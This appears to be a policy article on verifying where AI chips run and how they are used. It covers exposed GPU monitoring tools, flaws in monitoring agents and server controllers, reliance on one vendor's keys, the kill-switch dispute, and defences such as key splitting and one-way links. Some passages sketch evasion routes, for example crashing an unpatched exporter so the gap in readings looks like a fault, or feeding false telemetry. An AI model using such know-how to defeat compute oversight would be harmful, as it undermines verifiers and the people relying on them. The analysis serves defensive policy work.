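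Other operators do not even require a password. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found more than 12,000 NVIDIA GPUs, linked to nearly 300 organisations, through monitoring tools that anyone on the internet could query. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), the tools revealed each chip's exact model and unique identifier.

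Thirty-two of those chips were B300s at internet addresses that appeared to be Chinese. American rules bar B300s from China without a licence, but Lava warned that an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere, so the finding does not prove a violation. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that NVIDIA did not deny the finding but called smuggling a "nonfactor". A leak like this can help a verifier as well as a spy, but a careful smuggler would prevent it by setting a password.

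If an operator has deposited hashes of its logs with an outsider, an intruder cannot alter old entries without creating a mismatch, but the hashes don't stop the intruder from copying the logs.

### Agents on every server

The harm a hijacked monitoring agent can do depends largely on what it can change. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent is read-only and open-source, and customers can save a sample of its output to their own disks to see what it collects. An attacker who broke into the service could steal readings from the whole fleet, but the agent is not designed to change a server's settings.

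Even a monitoring tool that only reports readings can be attacked. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, the NVIDIA monitoring tool through which Lava found the exposed GPUs. Without logging in, an attacker could overload the tool and possibly obtain information from it. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, a Ugandan security notice, warns that a long attack could also destabilise the server. NVIDIA has since fixed the flaw, but a dishonest tenant who could reach an unpatched copy might crash it to leave a gap in the readings that looks like an ordinary fault.

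The baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside a server, lets administrators switch the server on and off, replace its firmware and reinstall its operating system remotely. An intruder who took one over could stop a training run, or install software that feeds false readings to the monitoring agent. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Lava found 36,872 of these controllers reachable from the internet, nearly 25,000 of which gave out data derived from passwords before anyone had logged in. The controllers can also report power and temperature, but a verifier would do better to get those readings from a source that cannot reinstall the server's operating system.

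An update can add functions to a read-only agent, so it may not stay read-only. An attacker who took control of the updates could reach every enrolled server at once. Publishing the agent's source code helps only if customers check, at installation and after each update, that the program they are running was built from that code.

### One vendor's keys

Attestation of NVIDIA chips depends on NVIDIA at almost every step, so if its service went offline, verifiers everywhere could stop getting results on the same day. If someone stole the key that signs the results, they could forge a passing result for any machine until NVIDIA replaced the key. The hackers who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 forged login tokens in a similar way.

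NVIDIA is also open to political pressure. It has to obey American law, and in November 2026 it announced a national security team of people with government experience. The team will deal with the intelligence community and assess risks to NVIDIA's products, services and customers, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*. NVIDIA has not said that the team will use customers' telemetry, but a foreign operator that has to send its readings to NVIDIA may want an assurance that the team won't use them. Malaysia's trade minister has also urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, as *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports.

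A cloud company that needs NVIDIA's next chips can hardly refuse to install its monitoring software. NVIDIA reportedly told cloud companies to keep Chinese customers below half of their business on new contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The Financial Times, which The Vanguard USA cites, based its report on five people familiar with the matter, and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. Some distributors have reportedly gone further and refuse to supply any company that rents computing to Chinese businesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

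A vendor can also be too lenient. NVIDIA earns money from every chip it sells and has repeatedly played down smuggling, so a verifier in any country has reason to want an independent check of NVIDIA's counts.

### The dispute over hidden controls

In 2025, fear that chip-tracking tools could also control chips led to a public dispute between NVIDIA and the Chinese government. American legislators had already proposed the Chip Security Act, the bill on locating exported chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it sold in China. (A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.) TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in NVIDIA's chips. In its statement,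 the regulator did not name the experts or describe how the technology worked.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). NVIDIA replied that evening, saying its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

NVIDIA set out its position more fully in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches (controls that let someone disable a chip remotely) and should have none, because hackers could exploit a built-in control and the owner could not remove it. It accepted optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

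NVIDIA cited the Clipper Chip as its historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption chip in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, makes the same comparison and adds that an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the access mechanism in 1994 and that only one commercial phone included the chip. Clipper gave the government a way into private conversations, so the comparison suits a kill switch better than a location check, which measures how quickly a chip replies.

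NVIDIA's denial did not restore its business in China. In September 2025, the same regulator told Chinese companies to stop testing and ordering another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report cited in TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*. In January 2026, China blocked most imports of the more powerful H200. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists several possible motives, including support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining with Washington, so the bans are weak evidence that Chinese officials believed the backdoors existed.

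Between those two bans, in December 2025, NVIDIA announced the monitoring software that became Fleet Intelligence. It fitted the terms of the August statement, since customers would choose whether to install it and it could not alter a GPU. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged that optional software would do little against smuggling. In November 2026, NVIDIA decided to require the software for cloud companies outside the United States. This addresses Jacobs's objection but undermines NVIDIA's earlier distinction, because the software is no longer optional for those companies, though it still cannot disable a chip.

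Outsiders cannot easily prove that no hidden control exists. Anyone can read the agent's published code, but it does not show what the chip's firmware and circuits could do. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, finds no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel has acknowledged disabling customers' chips over an export violation.

### A chip that reports and a chip that can be stopped

A chip designed only for reporting responds to checks, such as a location challenge, and keeps working whatever the result. To let someone else stop a chip, engineers have to add a mechanism that prevents it from running without authorisation. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed one called offline licensing. Each licence would allow a chip a limited amount of processing, and the owner would have to renew it periodically.

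If a location service breaks down, a verifier loses some records, but if a licensing service stays down for longer than the licences last, chips stop working, including any that hospitals or power companies rely on. Someone who stole the key for issuing licences could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely.

The Chip Security Act concerns reporting. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading it as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that the Senate version would also have the Commerce and Defense departments examine ways to modify how illegally acquired chips function. Both accounts can be true, because a bill can order a study of shutdown methods without requiring anyone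 to install one.

Supporters of location checks point out that little is known about chips after they are sold. Dorsey (2026) writes of the most advanced chips in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that "we have no idea where they go". Transformer notes that checks based on network delay don't need a kill switch or a backdoor. Security specialists cited by TRT World think engineers can build them without weakening the chip or exposing customers' work.

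In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes a broader case for hardware safeguards. Most countries cannot train leading models and depend on open-weight ones. Gomes argues that if governments restrict those models, users will turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and regulators will see less than before. Gomes would let the weights circulate and use attestation to check what people run on the chips, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would also reduce dependence on one American company, but replacing the chips already in use would take years.

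Opponents reply that any required mechanism could give attackers a way in, and that chips already sold may keep its flaws long after engineers improve the design. This risk seems manageable for location checks. Recent chips can already sign a challenge, so the check adds a timed reply and a database of results, and the database is probably easier to attack. A similar flaw in a shutdown mechanism could let an attacker disable thousands of chips.

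Foreign buyers may still expect location checks to lead to controls that can stop a chip from running. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require a chip to have an active licence to run, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. He argues that location checks reveal smuggling only after it has happened. China gave no evidence for its complaint about the H20, but Foster's plan gives some basis for its worry about future chips.

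### Misuse by governments and competitors

A government that can read the records could use them for purposes unrelated to limits on AI. It could pass a foreign developer's plans to a domestic rival, or use the records to choose which data centres to sabotage in a conflict. It could also investigate only the companies it dislikes. Compute accounting almost always leaves some hours unexplained, so an official looking for a pretext would usually find one. Published rules on how large a gap justifies an inspection would make selective investigation harder.

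Many compute providers compete with their own customers, which gives them a commercial reason to misuse customers' records. Nanos and colleagues report that a growing number of neoclouds sell inference from the same machines they rent out. Such a company could use a rival's bills and telemetry to tell when the rival had started a large run, how fast its service was growing and when it was short of chips. It could then time price increases to take advantage. Nanos and colleagues do not describe a provider doing this, but their list of common design mistakes includes letting staff open customers' logs without permission.

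Leading developers make spying harder by renting bare metal clusters and generally limiting the provider's staff to read-only access. This can also weaken the provider as a witness, because it can testify only to what it can see. The provider would still have the bill, the allocation records and the building's power meter readings, which are enough to establish chip-hours and dates.

### Defences in use and defences proposed

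Passwords, and keys that each opened only one customer's records, would have prevented most of the leaks that Lava and SemiAnalysis found. A system that rival companies or governments have to trust needs further defences, most of which exist in other fields but not yet for AI training records.

| Defence | Already in use | Only proposed for training records |
|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | Developers limit what cloud staff can do on rented clusters | Nobody who runs the machines can edit or delete the logs |
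| Several independent verifiers | Public logs let outsiders check websites' certificates | A second body checks AI chips against its own reference values |
| Signed and audited agents | NVIDIA publishes its agent's code | Outside auditors approve and sign every update |
| Split records | Companies divide valuable keys among several people | No single organisation can open the whole store |
| One-way data links | Power stations send readings out without letting commands in | A data centre sends telemetry to a verifier the same way |

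Using several verifiers helps only if they do not all get their reference values from NVIDIA. An independent verifier would need to examine the firmware itself, which NVIDIA would have to allow.

To split records, an operator can encrypt the log and divide the key so that any two of three organisations can rebuild it, but one alone learns nothing. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and all sums keep only the remainder after division by 11. A computer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5, and calculates three shares:

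- 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves 1
- 7 + (2 × 5) = 17, which leaves 6
- 7 + (3 × 5) = 22, which leaves 0

The holders of the first two shares, 1 and 6, subtract 1 from 6 to get the random number, 5. They then subtract 5 from the first share to get −4, which is the same as 7 in this arithmetic. Someone with only the first share cannot rule out any key from 0 to 10. Real keys use far larger numbers.

How many parties must agree to open the log is a political choice. If the United States, China and a neutral body each held a share of the key, requiring two shares would let any two of them read the records without the third, while requiring all three would let any one of them block an investigation.

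A one-way link, or data diode, is a cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If a power meter sent its readings out through one, an attacker who broke into the verifier's computers could not use the cable to reach the data centre. Because the receiving end has no way to signal that a message was lost, the meter would have to number its messages and send each more than once. Attestation does not work over such a link alone, because the verifier has to send the chip a fresh random number. An inspector could bring the number in by hand, but a location check also times the round trip, so it needs a two-way connection.
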